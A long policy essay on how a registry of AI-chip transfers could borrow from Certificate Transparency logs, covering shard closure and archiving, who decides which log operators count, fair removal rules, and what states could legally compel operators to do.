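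Load should be less of a problem for a chip registry. If a registry covered ten million chips and each changed hands ten times, it would have 100 million entries, about a ninth of what Nessie held when it failed. Only registered dealers could submit records, so the operator would know who caused a sudden surge. The registry would still need enough capacity for inspectors from every member state to download all its records at the same time.

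### How operators close a shard

Most logs close on schedule. Once a shard's period, often half a year, has passed, no browser needs its receipts. Chrome then moves the shard to "rejected" and no longer requires the operator to run it. In one batch, Chrome removed seven shards for the first half of 2025, belonging to Google, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Chrome encourages operators to switch off rejected logs and securely delete their signing keys. Deleting a key is sensible because it can no longer be stolen, and anyone can still check old signatures with the public key.

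Operators and browsers don't always agree on when a shard has closed. Geomys announced on 12 January 2026 that it would shut down Tuscolo2025h2, its shard for the second half of 2025. The shard stopped accepting certificates the next day, and Geomys took it offline on 19 January. After Filippo Valsorda reported that the shutdown had gone smoothly, Ayer pointed out that Chrome still listed the shard as usable.

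Valsorda saw little difference between a log that had stopped growing and one that was offline, since neither would gain any entries. Ayer answered that a new monitor could no longer check for itself that the shard contained no unexpired certificates. All the certificates in it had expired, so nobody was at risk. But monitors that try to follow every log on Chrome's list would raise false alarms, and people might start to ignore the alarms. Geomys put the shard back online for reading within hours, and IPng Networks paused the closure of two of its own.

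Chrome's Joe DeBlasio apologised the next day. Chrome was changing log states by hand, in batches, and had not told operators when to expect the changes. Chrome's policy did not allow operators to switch off a usable log, even after its period had ended. DeBlasio was working on software that would change a log's state automatically a week after its period ended.

The mix-up happened among a handful of engineers who were on good terms and answered one another within a day. Operators and customs authorities in rival states would probably take longer to sort out a similar one, and might suspect the other side of taking the log down on purpose. A chip registry could avoid some of this by publishing each shard's closing date when it admits the shard, and requiring operators to keep the shard readable until every relying party has confirmed the change.

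### The volunteer archive

CT's rules do not require anyone to keep the records of a closed log. Google used to keep copies of many old logs but gradually stopped adding more. In September 2025, *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) proposed storing closed logs at the Internet Archive, an American non-profit library. Google accepted this as a replacement, and in January 2026 *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google would switch off its own copies within days.

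The archive stores each log as a series of zip files of up to about 16 million entries each. Every file also includes the final tree head and enough hashes to check its contents, so a reader doesn't have to trust the Internet Archive or whoever uploaded the file. The first example, a DigiCert log from 2018 with 90,785,920 entries, took up 61.2 GiB.

Volunteers have had to work around practical problems. Tuscolo2025h2 was larger than the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 GB per item, so Geomys offered it through BitTorrent, which works only as long as somebody keeps sharing the files. Reading the archive also takes some expertise. In *Parsing & Accessing Shutdown Shards from Internet Archieve*, a user called umar (2026) had unzipped a file but could not work out how to extract the certificates until Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt pointed to software that could extract them.

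Two large logs came close to disappearing in 2026. On 26 May, DigiCert gave nine days' notice that it would switch off a group of old shards (Roos 2026, *DigiCert*). Volunteers had not yet copied two of them, the Sphinx and Wyvern shards for the second half of 2025. Valsorda calculated that copying each one would take four million requests, or about a month and a half at the rate DigiCert appeared to allow. DigiCert postponed the shutdown of those two and relaxed its rate limits after Valsorda asked a second time, the day before the deadline. Valsorda finished downloading both on 8 June.

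### Chip records need to last longer

Losing those shards would have been a pity for researchers, but it would not have affected anyone's browser. At the end of 2025 a website certificate could last at most 398 days, and Random Number Digest's *April 2025* (2025) reports that the industry has voted to cut this in steps to 47 days. An AI chip has no expiry date, and its owners may use and resell it for many years, so its records would not be safe to discard while the chip still works.

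Suppose a Chilean company buys chip 4417 in 2027 and sells it to a Kenyan university in 2033, long after the operator closed the 2027 shard. If the company kept its inclusion proof and somebody trustworthy kept the shard's final tree head, Kenyan customs can confirm that the 2027 purchase is on record. But they can't rule out that the company also recorded a sale of the same chip to someone else later in 2027. They need the whole shard to check that, for much the same reason that Ayer wanted Tuscolo2025h2 back online.

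A registry could ask owners to record all their chips again every few years in a current shard. Buyers would then rarely need the old shards, and owners would get fresh receipts from operators in good standing. Inspectors would still need the old shards, because an owner who had secretly passed on 500 chips could leave them out of the new declaration, and inspectors would notice only by comparing it with the earlier records.

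The registry should therefore not leave old shards to volunteers, or to the operator alone. It could forbid an operator to close a shard until custodians in at least two other countries had downloaded every entry and recomputed the final root hash. The records would then survive the operator's bankruptcy or a court order in its home country. CT's archive offers less protection against these risks, since both Google's old copies and the collection that replaced them belong to American organisations. Storage would cost very little, because 100 million chip records would take up about 70 GB if each were the size of an entry in DigiCert's 2018 log.

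Custodians could not alter an old shard unnoticed as long as others kept its final tree head. But over a chip's lifetime, someone might become able to forge the signature on that tree head, for example with a quantum computer. The other operators could guard against this by countersigning the tree head when the shard closes and again whenever they adopt a stronger signature method.

Copying the records makes them harder to keep confidential, since a full copy would reveal to a rival state who holds which chips and where. Storing only hashes abroad would keep this secret, but nobody could recover lost records from the hashes. The custodians could instead hold encrypted copies and divide the decryption key among several states, so that, for example, any three out of five could open the records together. If three of the five lost their parts of the key or refused to cooperate, nobody could read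 the copies. The registry would have to weigh that risk against the risk of three states opening the records without permission.

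## Who decides which operators count?

Anyone can run a Certificate Transparency (CT) log, but its receipts are useless until a browser maker lists the log. Google and Apple each keep a list, and Mozilla's Firefox relies on Google's. Mozilla takes no applications but reserves the right to disqualify any log (Wilson 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Two American companies therefore make most of the decisions, and a certificate authority that wants its certificates to work everywhere has to satisfy both.

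### How a log gets onto the list

A new operator applies to Chrome through the bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser. The operator gives contact details and describes its logs, which Google then tests. Google asks operators to accept a special root certificate so that it can submit its own certificates and time how long each takes to appear in the log.

Chrome requires a log to be available 99% of the time over 90 days, which allows about 21.6 hours of downtime. Google used to measure this with a single kind of request, for the latest tree head. In 2023 it announced tests of nearly every kind of request a log has to answer, and since March 2024 a log fails if its availability for any one of them falls below 99% (Ibarra Lopez 2023, *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*). Several existing logs were already below that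 level. Google promised to take no action against them as long as they got no worse, while new logs had to comply from the start (Ibarra Lopez 2023, *New availability requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*). In a chip registry, a government whose operators applied late would probably complain about such an exemption.

Passing the tests does not guarantee that a log will be accepted. Chrome includes logs at its "sole discretion" and can remove them "at any time, and for any reason". Apple can also reject or retire any log at its discretion, and it requires 99% availability "as measured by Apple". After Apple accepts a log, certificate authorities must wait at least 74 days before they can rely on its receipts.

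### Google judges its own logs

Google runs logs, decides whether its own and everyone else's are good enough, and makes Chrome, the browser that relies on them. The log team and the Chrome team are separate, but both are part of Google.

In October 2016, Chrome had to decide whether to keep trusting Aviator, a log run by Google, its own maker. Aviator had promised to add certificates within 24 hours, but a few heavy users submitted more than it could process, and the delay reached 26.2 hours. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, admitted for the log team that this broke both the CT standard and Chrome's policy. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome asked the mailing list whether to remove the log. Sleevi saw a case for zero tolerance, which would dispel any suspicion that Google favoured itself. But Aviator had eventually added every certificate, so the lapse could have hidden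 a bad one for only about two hours longer than the rules allowed. Most people who replied wanted leniency. Rob Stradling, then at the certificate authority Comodo, doubted that anyone could comply with the policy if Google couldn't, and feared that removal would discourage others from running logs.

Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Aviator would stay trusted, just as logs run by Venafi, DigiCert and Symantec had stayed trusted after their own lapses. The log team nevertheless agreed to stop accepting certificates on 1 December, because some people would see favouritism whatever the arguments.

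Google had already faced a similar complaint that May. In *Pilot and Aviator RFC compliance*, Bowen (2016) pointed out that two Google logs had accepted certificates without a valid chain of signatures, which the CT standard forbids. Bowen considered this minor and did not want Chrome to remove the logs. Iñigo Barreira objected that Google's past decisions left no room for a "low impact" violation. Chrome removed neither log. Google's leniency seems reasonable in both cases, but nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

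There are good arguments for letting one company decide. Chrome's users are the ones at risk if a bad log stays on the list, so Google has a reason to remove it and is clearly responsible if it doesn't. Google can also act quickly: it publishes a new list every day, and Acer described a rota of engineers who aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. After the DigiCert break-in of 2020, Chrome did not need the other operators to agree on what had happened. A chip registry would benefit from some of that speed, but rival governments are unlikely to let one company, or one another, remove logs at will.

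### Two decisions about WoSign

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority that had secretly bought its competitor StartCom, lost two disputes with Chrome over its logs. In the first, in April 2016, Chrome refused to include a WoSign log. The log had missed its deadline for adding certificates during a first round of testing (Sleevi, 2016, *Pending CT Log Disqualification*). Chrome let WoSign try again with the same log and key, but the log's availability fell below 99% in the second round.

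WoSign's engineer, posting as liangdong, replied that most of the supposed outages were timeouts that WoSign's own monitor had rarely recorded. That monitor was in Los Angeles, checked the log every minute and waited up to ten seconds for a response. A monitor in another place, or with a different time limit, could get a different result, and the operator had no control over the network between the monitor and the log. The engineer suggested a public page showing every log's outages as they happened.

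Sleevi answered that the requirement was 99% "as measured by Google". Peter Bowen worked out that a test every two minutes would make 64,800 tests in 90 days, so a log could fail 648 of them and still pass. He asked how many seconds Google waited before it counted a failure. Sleevi would not say, partly because an exact description might let an operator pass the tests while acting against the community's interests.

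There is no sign that Chrome refused the log because it was Chinese. Chrome removed another operator's log, Certly.IO, at the same time, also over uptime. Shortly afterwards it admitted a log run by CNNIC, which manages China's .cn domain, because the log had met the requirements since CNNIC applied in February. Google had stopped trusting CNNIC's certificates only a year earlier, a decision that CNNIC's *Declaration* (2015) called "unacceptable and unintelligible". In 2026 Chrome also rejected the Raio logs run by Cloudflare, a large American company, over availability.

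Still, if there had been bias, WoSign could not have proved it. If an American agency refused a Chinese chip log based on measurements it would not explain, the Chinese government might well treat the refusal as a sanction and reject an American log in return. China also filters internet traffic at its borders, so each side could blame the other for the timeouts.

Chrome had better evidence for its second decision, which was to remove a WoSign log. It had invited WoSign to apply again with a new address and key, and later admitted the log. In December 2017 Graham Edgecombe reported that the log had issued a receipt for a certificate but still had not added it more than a year later. Andrew Ayer then checked every receipt embedded in the certificates in public logs. In *WoSign log failure to incorporate entry within the MMD* (2017), Ayer counted 18 receipts for certificates that WoSign had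 failed to add, and attached them all. O'Brien (2018), in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, set the log's removal for 12 February. The operator, which had renamed itself WoTrus, had neither identified the fault nor given convincing assurances that it would not recur.

Each of those receipts carried WoSign's own signature, so a Chinese expert could check them as easily as an American one. WoSign could have claimed that its key was stolen, but Chrome would have had to remove a log with a stolen key anyway. This kind of evidence is much better for a chip registry.

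Even so, a Chinese official might have asked why Aviator kept its trusted status when it had also missed its promised deadline. The cases did differ, since Aviator was about two hours late and WoSign's log was more than a year late. Chrome drew a similar distinction in *StartCom Log misbehaving*, which compared the StartCom log with Aviator and found that StartCom's had repeatedly lost certificates over a sustained period, with no incident report. But Chrome was drawing these distinctions case by case, and a government on the losing side would have wanted them in writing beforehand.

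### Chinese and Russian browsers with their own lists

A company that dislikes Chrome's decisions can make its own browser and its own list. ZoTrus did this in China for SM2 certificates. According to ZoTrus' *SM2 Certificate Transparency (SM2 CT)*, Chinese cloud companies host the three logs, two in Guangzhou and one in Guizhou. ZoTrus runs two of them, and a firm called CerSign runs the third. ZoTrus also issues certificates and makes ZT Browser, so it decides whose receipts the browser accepts. It therefore has all the roles that Google has, with far fewer other operators to check it. Its founder, Richard Wang, is a former chief executive of WoSign.

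ZT Browser has had trouble getting other certificate authorities to take part. ZoTrus' *ZT Browser released the official version* set July 2023 as the date for adopting Chrome's policy. ZoTrus' *ZT Browser makes certificate transparency more transparent* (2023) postponed this to January 2024 because the standard was unfinished and authorities needed time to upgrade their systems, and ZoTrus' *About the ZT Browser UI displaying the "SM2 Certificate Transparency" icon* postponed it again to January 2025. In the meantime, the browser only displayed a notice that a certificate was not in the logs. Authorities had little reason to hurry while their certificates still worked without receipts, and chip dealers would probably behave the same way if customs officers only recorded missing receipts.

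Böck reports in *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* that after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, certificate authorities including DigiCert and Sectigo revoked Russian certificates or refused to issue new ones. The Russian government responded by setting up its own certificate authority. According to Yandex's *National certification authority certificates*, Yandex Browser at first accepted the new authority's certificates only for websites on a public list, but has relied on a CT log instead for those issued after 19 May 2022.

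Yandex copied much of Chrome's approach. It requires 99% availability by its own measurements and can remove a log at any time. It also requires a receipt from its own log, much as Chrome once required one from Google. It plans to require a second receipt from any other log on its list. For other certificate authorities, it follows Google's policy.

The pressure to use the Russian system has increased. Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reports that GlobalSign, a Japanese certificate authority, began revoking Russian companies' certificates by mid-June 2026. Within days its revocation list included more than 300 domains belonging to 44 companies, including Rosneft and Gazprombank. Russia's digital ministry then urged people to install the state's certificates. The revocations were the certificate authority's decision and required no action from log operators. But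 a state that lost access to a shared chip registry would probably react in the same way, and it could easily copy the software to run its own.

### Who would refuse an unregistered chip?

Browser makers have power over logs because a browser can refuse to open a website. A chip registry would need relying parties that could refuse something just as important to the owner of a chip. Nobody has settled who they would be, but there are several candidates:

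| Relying party | What it could refuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customs office | Import or export | It sees a chip only at the border, and smugglers avoid it |
| Export-licensing office | New licences for a buyer with missing chips | The buyer may find a supplier in another country |
| Chip maker | Software updates, repairs and replacements | There are few makers, and a chip can keep working without updates |
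| Cloud company | Installing or renting out the chip | A secret project would use its own data centre |
| Treaty body | Confirmation that a state is complying | It has no physical control over chips |

Chip makers come closest to the browser's position, since they deal with the same chip repeatedly and their customers need them. But the leading designers of AI chips are American, so a registry that relied on them alone would put American companies in Google's position, in a field where governments care much more. Every state has a customs office, but it would check a chip perhaps once or twice in the chip's life, whereas a browser checks receipts whenever it connects to a website.

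The chip could also check its own receipts and refuse to run without them, but it would need an up-to-date log list. Chrome stops requiring receipts if its copy of the list is 70 days old, since an outdated browser might otherwise reject certificates that rely on newer logs. If a chip followed the same rule, its owner could escape the registry by keeping it offline for ten weeks. If the chip instead stopped working when its list expired, the list's publisher could disable chips around the world by withholding updates. Countries that import their chips would surely object to that, so it seems better to leave the checking to customs offices and companies.

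Google both keeps Chrome's list and makes the browser that enforces it. For chips, a treaty body could decide which logs count, while customs offices, licensing offices and chip makers enforced that list by refusing chips without receipts from those logs. No single enforcer could then pick the operators, but the treaty body would depend on the enforcers to respect its decisions.

### One list, or one for each state

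Each state could keep its own list of accepted logs. Suppose American customs accept logs A, B and C, Chinese customs accept C, D and E, and each demands two receipts. A seller who collects receipts from A, C and D satisfies both. If the lists had no log in common, the seller would need four receipts, which is still a small burden. Certificate authorities already choose their logs to satisfy both Chrome and Apple.

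Sales within one country are harder to monitor. A Chinese dealer selling to a Chinese laboratory would need receipts only from D and E. If both operators were Chinese, they could issue the receipts and hide the sale from foreign inspectors. With a common list, the registry could require a receipt for every transfer, including domestic ones, from an operator that the other side trusts.

But the members would have to agree on how to change a common list. If removing a log required every state's consent, each state could protect its own dishonest operator, and if it required only a majority, a group of allies could vote out a rival's logs. Mozilla's arrangement with Chrome suggests a compromise in which states would use the common list by default, but any state could stop counting a particular log at its own border after publishing its reasons. A state that did this unfairly would mostly inconvenience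 its own importers. If it suspended so many logs that nobody could meet its requirements, it would in effect have left the registry.

Smaller states might prefer to copy a larger one's list. Some apps failed when developers did this with Chrome's list. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes a library, maintained by one person in his spare time, that fetched Chrome's list whenever an app started and crashed if the format was unexpected. Apps from McDonald's, UPS, several banks and other companies stopped opening, which affected tens of millions of people.

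Google has since stopped adding new logs to the lists it sends to such apps. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* also announced deliberate interruptions of up to four hours, between July and November 2026, to get developers' attention. As a last resort for apps that cannot be updated in time, Google added two imitation logs whose private keys anyone can download. An app that accepts their receipts keeps working but can no longer check whether a certificate is in a real log.

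Google has a good reason for this, because it must be able to change its list in an emergency without breaking other people's software. Android, which publishes its own list, gives the same reason for discouraging copies. But a customs office in a small country shouldn't have to rely on a list whose owner has no obligations to it. A common list would need a stable format, and every member would need notice of routine changes.

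### Fair rules for removing a log

WoSign's complaint about Google's monitor is a reason to test each log from several countries. Probes in the United States, China, Brazil, India and Switzerland could each contact a log every two minutes, and the registry could count the log as down only when at least three probes failed at the same time. A broken cable between two countries would then not disqualify an operator. But a log that only American inspectors could not reach would also pass. The registry would therefore also need a minimum uptime measured from each country, say 95%, and a copy of the log elsewhere that inspectors could use while engineers looked for the cause of an outage.

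Operators also need to know what the probes are doing. In December 2023 Xiaoming Yang of TrustAsia asked Ibarra Lopez for details that would help TrustAsia tell network faults from server faults. Two days later Ibarra Lopez gave the name that Google's probe uses and said it sends most kinds of request about once every three minutes. Chrome also publishes availability figures for each log. In *Additional log compliance monitoring data available*, DeBlasio (2026) added figures for the last 24 hours after people said that 90-day averages were hard to interpret.

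This is a clear improvement on 2016, but Sleevi's worry about operators gaming the tests still applies. An operator that recognises Google's probe could give it better service than other users. A chip registry could publish its time limits and pass marks in advance, run some tests under unannounced names, and release all the results afterwards.

Publishing the criteria does not prevent every dispute. When Mozilla updated its policy in October 2025, Rob Stradling and Winston de Greef disagreed about whether Chrome required logs to keep adding newly trusted certificate authorities, or only to have a complete set when they applied. IPng's operators had copied a set at the start and were not updating it. Ryan Dickson of Chrome settled the dispute by confirming that logs had to keep adding new authorities. If experienced engineers can misread such a rule, a hostile government could use it as a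 pretext. The registry would therefore need somebody to give binding interpretations before an operator got into trouble.

WoSign's only appeal in 2016 was a few emails to the person who had announced the decision. A chip registry could instead have a small panel hear appeals, excluding members from the operator's state and from the state that made the accusation. If an operator had signed two contradictory tree heads, or somebody might have stolen its key, the registry could suspend the log at once and hear the appeal later. Poor availability does less harm, so the registry could give the operator a warning and a few weeks to fix it.

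Sleevi argued during the Aviator debate that removing a log should not be a serious event. Tom Ritter agreed that users should not notice a removal, but thought it a big deal for an organisation to hear that its investment was "not good enough". A government might be even more upset, so it would help to let a removed operator return, as Chrome let WoSign do after 2016. Chrome requires a returning operator to use a new key, because accepting the old one could make receipts from the period of the fault valid again.

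## What could a state force an operator to do, and does a second jurisdiction help?

A registry can drop a log that breaks its rules, but an operator may be more afraid of its own government, which can fine it, detain its staff or close it. That government could order the operator to hand over confidential records, sign something false, refuse another country's transfers or shut down. Most of the relevant statutes were written to obtain data, so they fit the other three orders less well. Nobody has tested any of these statutes on a chip log, and the table is based only on a reading of their texts.

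| Order to the operator | Powers that clearly cover it | Powers that only might |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over records | China's data and intelligence laws; US subpoenas and sanctions law; US warrants served on a cloud host | US national security letters and surveillance orders; UK warrants and capability notices |
| Sign a false receipt or split view | None | China's intelligence law; UK national security notices; US court orders for technical help |
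| Refuse a party's records | US sanctions law, apart from a possible exemption for information | China's rules on prohibited information and data exports |
| Shut down | China's data law, as a penalty for serious breaches | China's emergency network restrictions; US sanctions law; UK national security notices |

### Handing over confidential records

China's powers are the broadest. In DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a translation of the statute, Article 35 requires any organisation or individual to cooperate when police or security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies need "strict approval", but the article does not require a court to give it. An organisation that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $74,000). Article 30 of CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic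 of China* (2026), a translation of the version amended in October 2025, also requires network operators to give these agencies technical support. Both laws would almost certainly apply to a Chinese log operator.

The same data law would make it harder for a Chinese operator to serve foreign inspectors. Article 36 forbids anyone to give data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. In serious cases the fine can reach 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing a Chinese agency, and the operator can lose its licence. An American customs officer who downloaded the log from a server in Shanghai might put the operator in breach. But the article allows for treaties, so the agreement that set up the registry could give approval in advance.

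American powers over data are narrower but still broad. The FBI can send a company a national security letter, which demands records without a judge's approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, these letters can go only to communications providers, and they mainly obtain names, addresses, length of service and billing records. Each letter must identify a specific person, company, phone number or account. Even if a log operator counted as a communications provider, the FBI would probably learn who had an account but not which chips that customer had bought.

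The CLOUD Act of 2018 came out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Ireland. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then declared the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The resulting section of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether or not it is in the United States. The section applies only to communication and remote computing services, and a log operator may provide neither. But a cloud company that rents servers to the operator clearly offers remote computing, so prosecutors with a warrant could get the records from that company without contacting the operator.

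Sanctions law applies to every kind of company. Once the US president has declared an emergency, the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* lets the government investigate transactions in which foreigners have an interest and demand records of those transactions. Prosecutors can also subpoena ordinary business records. An American operator with readable records about foreign buyers would therefore probably have to disclose them.

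Surveillance orders might give the American government another way to compel an operator. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let it make communications providers help collect foreigners' messages without a separate court order for each target. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) notes that existing orders stay in force until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that the agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, and describes a continuing fight over renewal. Without Section 702, the government would generally have to convince a court that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. A Chinese ministry would obviously qualify, so the lapse protects private buyers more than governments.

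Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, order a telecommunications company to make itself able to carry out warrants. This order, called a technical capability notice, can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself, and the minister can send one to a company outside Britain. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to get the data. The act covers only postal and telecommunications operators, but it defines telecommunications operators broadly, and a government might try to include the operator of a log.

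The EU's Data Act instead limits what foreign governments can obtain. Article 32 (EUR-Lex) requires cloud companies to try to prevent them from getting non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, companies may comply with a foreign order only if that country's legal system meets certain conditions, such as letting a court review their objections. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *International governmental access to data* that a company must consult the relevant authority if a request might affect national security or defence, and that the authority's opinion is then binding.

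An American cloud company hosting a chip log in Frankfurt could receive an American warrant for the records and a German opinion forbidding it to comply. The EU rules give it a reason to resist, but an American court could still punish it for doing so.

### Signing something false

The statutes give much less support for ordering an operator to lie, though Chinese law comes closest to allowing it. The National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance and cooperation" from organisations and citizens, and police can detain people who obstruct them for up to 15 days. The legislature amended the law in 2018, but Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, still list this power. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended.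 An agency could argue that a false receipt counts as assistance, and a Chinese operator seems very unlikely to win that argument in court.

In Britain, a minister can give a telecommunications company a national security notice requiring it to take specified steps. *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, a part of the 2016 act, makes anything such a notice requires "lawful for all purposes". An operator that signed a false tree head under a notice might therefore have a complete defence in British courts, assuming a notice could require something so unusual.

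American courts faced a similar question in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write and sign software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. An order to hand over the signing key might be easier to get, and a government with the key could sign anything. In 2013 a US court ordered the email company Lavabit to give the FBI its encryption keys, and its owner eventually handed them over while closing the service. A chip log could keep its key in a device that signs but never reveals the key, although officials could still seize the device or order the staff to use it.

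A second jurisdiction helps most against false signatures. Hardenize (2021), a company that monitors website security, pointed out that a certificate authority and two log operators in the same country might all face legal orders to hide a certificate. A chip dealer and two log operators in the same country could face similar orders. But if foreign customs officers demand receipts from operators in two rival blocs, no government can get the full set of receipts through its own courts. It would have to steal a key or persuade a rival to help.

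Adding a country can also create a weakness. According to *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a leaflet from the American counterintelligence agency NCSC, companies in China must report security flaws in their software to the authorities and cannot share them overseas until officials have assessed them. If a Chinese chip-log operator used the same software as the other operators, as TrustAsia uses Google's, and found a flaw in it, the Chinese government might learn of the flaw weeks before the other operators did and could use it to break into their logs.

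### Refusing records and shutting down

American sanctions law gives the clearest power to make an operator exclude someone. It allows the government to "prevent or prohibit" dealings involving foreign property by anyone under American jurisdiction. If the government put a Chinese data-centre company on its sanctions list, an American operator would probably have to stop issuing receipts for that company's chips. The operator could argue that log entries fall under the statute's exemption for information and informational materials, but its lawyers might well advise against taking that risk.

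China could punish the operator for complying with another country's sanctions. The NCSC leaflet describes a 2021 law that lets Beijing retaliate against foreign companies that help carry out sanctions, but doesn't define how much help would trigger retaliation. An American operator with an office in Shanghai might be unable to obey both governments.

Beijing has its own ways to keep entries out of a log. Officials can order network operators to stop transmitting prohibited information and delete it (Article 52 in CSET's translation). They could try to use this power on an entry that revealed a military data centre. Monitors would notice a deletion, so a careful official would block the record before it entered the log. China can also impose export controls on data, which might stop Chinese dealers from submitting records to foreign logs.

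If one operator refuses a seller, operators in other countries can help only if their receipts are enough to complete the transfer. A rule that every transfer needs one Chinese and one American receipt would let either government veto any sale by ordering its operator to refuse. The registry could partly address this by letting sellers submit through a third operator, which would forward the record and sign a statement if it got no answer. That statement would be evidence of the refusal, and after a few days the registry could accept a substitute receipt.

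Several Chinese laws would let officials close a log. Officials can suspend a company's operations or revoke its licences for serious breaches of the data law. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, they can restrict network communications in a whole region. Intelligence staff can requisition communications equipment and buildings. The United States could cut off a foreign operator's income, since the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* cover bank payments in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

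The registry should survive any of these if it has operators elsewhere and copies of the records. That assumes the other operators don't share a supplier with the log that closed. If the Brazilian, Indian and Kenyan logs all rented servers from the same American cloud company, one American order could shut down all three.

### Five ways to get hold of an operator

An operator's registered address shows only one of the governments that can put pressure on it. A Swiss company that runs a log could also face pressure from the United States, Britain and China if it has an American parent, rents servers in London from an American cloud company, and employs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen with family in Shanghai.

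| Connection | State | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Switzerland | Fine the company, give it orders or dissolve it |
| Parent company | United States | Demand data the parent controls, or have it replace the managers |
| Server location | United Kingdom | Seize or unplug the machines |
| Cloud provider | United States | Have the provider copy the disks or close the account |
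| Staff nationality | China | Put pressure on the engineer or the family |

The American claim over the parent company is not unusual. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* says that, under a long-established international principle, a company must produce data it controls, wherever it keeps the data. Other governments could use this principle against operators with offices on their territory.

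Staff nationality is legally the weakest of the five. The NCSC leaflet warns that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms, but its publisher had an interest in stressing the danger, and the leaflet says it is not legal advice. An engineer in Zurich is harder to compel by law, though a state could still threaten the engineer's relatives without legal authority. The operator could require two people from different countries to approve any use of the signing key outside the normal software. It could also own its machines, as Geomys does for its Certificate Transparency (CT) log, so that no cloud company could copy the data on them.

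### Secret orders and warrant canaries

An operator may be forbidden to tell the registry about an order. A company that receives a national security letter may not disclose it if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or with diplomatic relations, or put someone in danger. Almost any order about a rival state's chips could meet the diplomatic condition. The company may still tell its lawyer and anyone whose help it needs, and the U.S. Code lets it ask a court to review the ban. In Britain, the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* forbids a company and its employees to reveal even the existence of a notice without the minister's permission. Chinese police can detain people who leak secrets about intelligence work, and prosecutors can charge them.

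Some companies have tried to get around such bans with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that the company has received no secret orders. When an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. But a court might treat that silence as a forbidden disclosure, particularly under a rule as strict as the British one, and a Chinese operator would be unwise to publish a canary at all.

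American law offers something similar. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that recipients may now publish how many of these letters they have had to comply with, but only as a range, and the lowest range always includes zero. A company with no letters and a company with 50 can therefore publish the same range.

Even a working canary gives readers little information. They can't tell whether an order covered one suspected smuggler or every record in the log, or whether there was no order and somebody forgot to update the page. By the time they notice, the government probably has the data. A registry could suspend any log whose canary disappears, but it might then lose several honest operators because of routine criminal investigations.

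### The trade-off between honesty and secrecy

False signatures can leave evidence that other operators and monitors can find, even if the operator must keep its orders secret, but disclosing records may leave none. A government also needs only one operator to disclose the records if every operator has a readable copy, but it needs several to falsify them.

Suppose each operator has a one in ten chance of facing an order it cannot resist, and that these chances are independent. The one in ten is invented, but it shows how the risks change as the registry adds operators:

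| Operators | Receipts required | Enough operators forced to lie, or to close | At least one forced to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 41% |

With three operators and two required receipts, a government must control two operators to hide a transfer or close two to stop the registry. How many receipts to require is a separate problem. If each operator independently has a 10% chance of facing an order it can't resist, the chance that at least two face one is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The risk of falsification is lower than 2.8%, because the compelled operators would also have to tell the same lie. However, orders to allied operators are unlikely to be independent.

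If a chip registry copied CT and gave every operator the full records, each country it added would make the records harder to falsify but also harder to keep secret. States with secret military data centres would therefore have a good reason to stay out.

### Keeping the records from the operators

The registry could stop operators from reading the records, most simply by logging only salted hashes. The seller adds a long random number, the salt, to each record before hashing it, and sends the operator only the hash. The seller and buyer keep the record and the salt, and show both to an inspector, who recomputes the hash and looks for it in the log. Someone who guesses chip 4417's serial number still can't find its entry, because they would also have to guess the salt. If a state ordered an operator to hand over its data, the operator could disclose only the hashes, their timestamps and whatever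 it knew about who submitted them.

If the log held only hashes, it would lose most of its usefulness to monitors. They could no longer search for chips leaving the Netherlands. If a dealer sold the same chip twice, the two entries would have unrelated hashes, so nobody would notice. A Chilean company with 500 chips could show inspectors 400 records, and the inspectors could not tell that another 100 hashes belonged to it. The registry could tag each entry with an account number, which would reveal the missing 100, but anyone who matched the number to the company would also learn how many chips it had.

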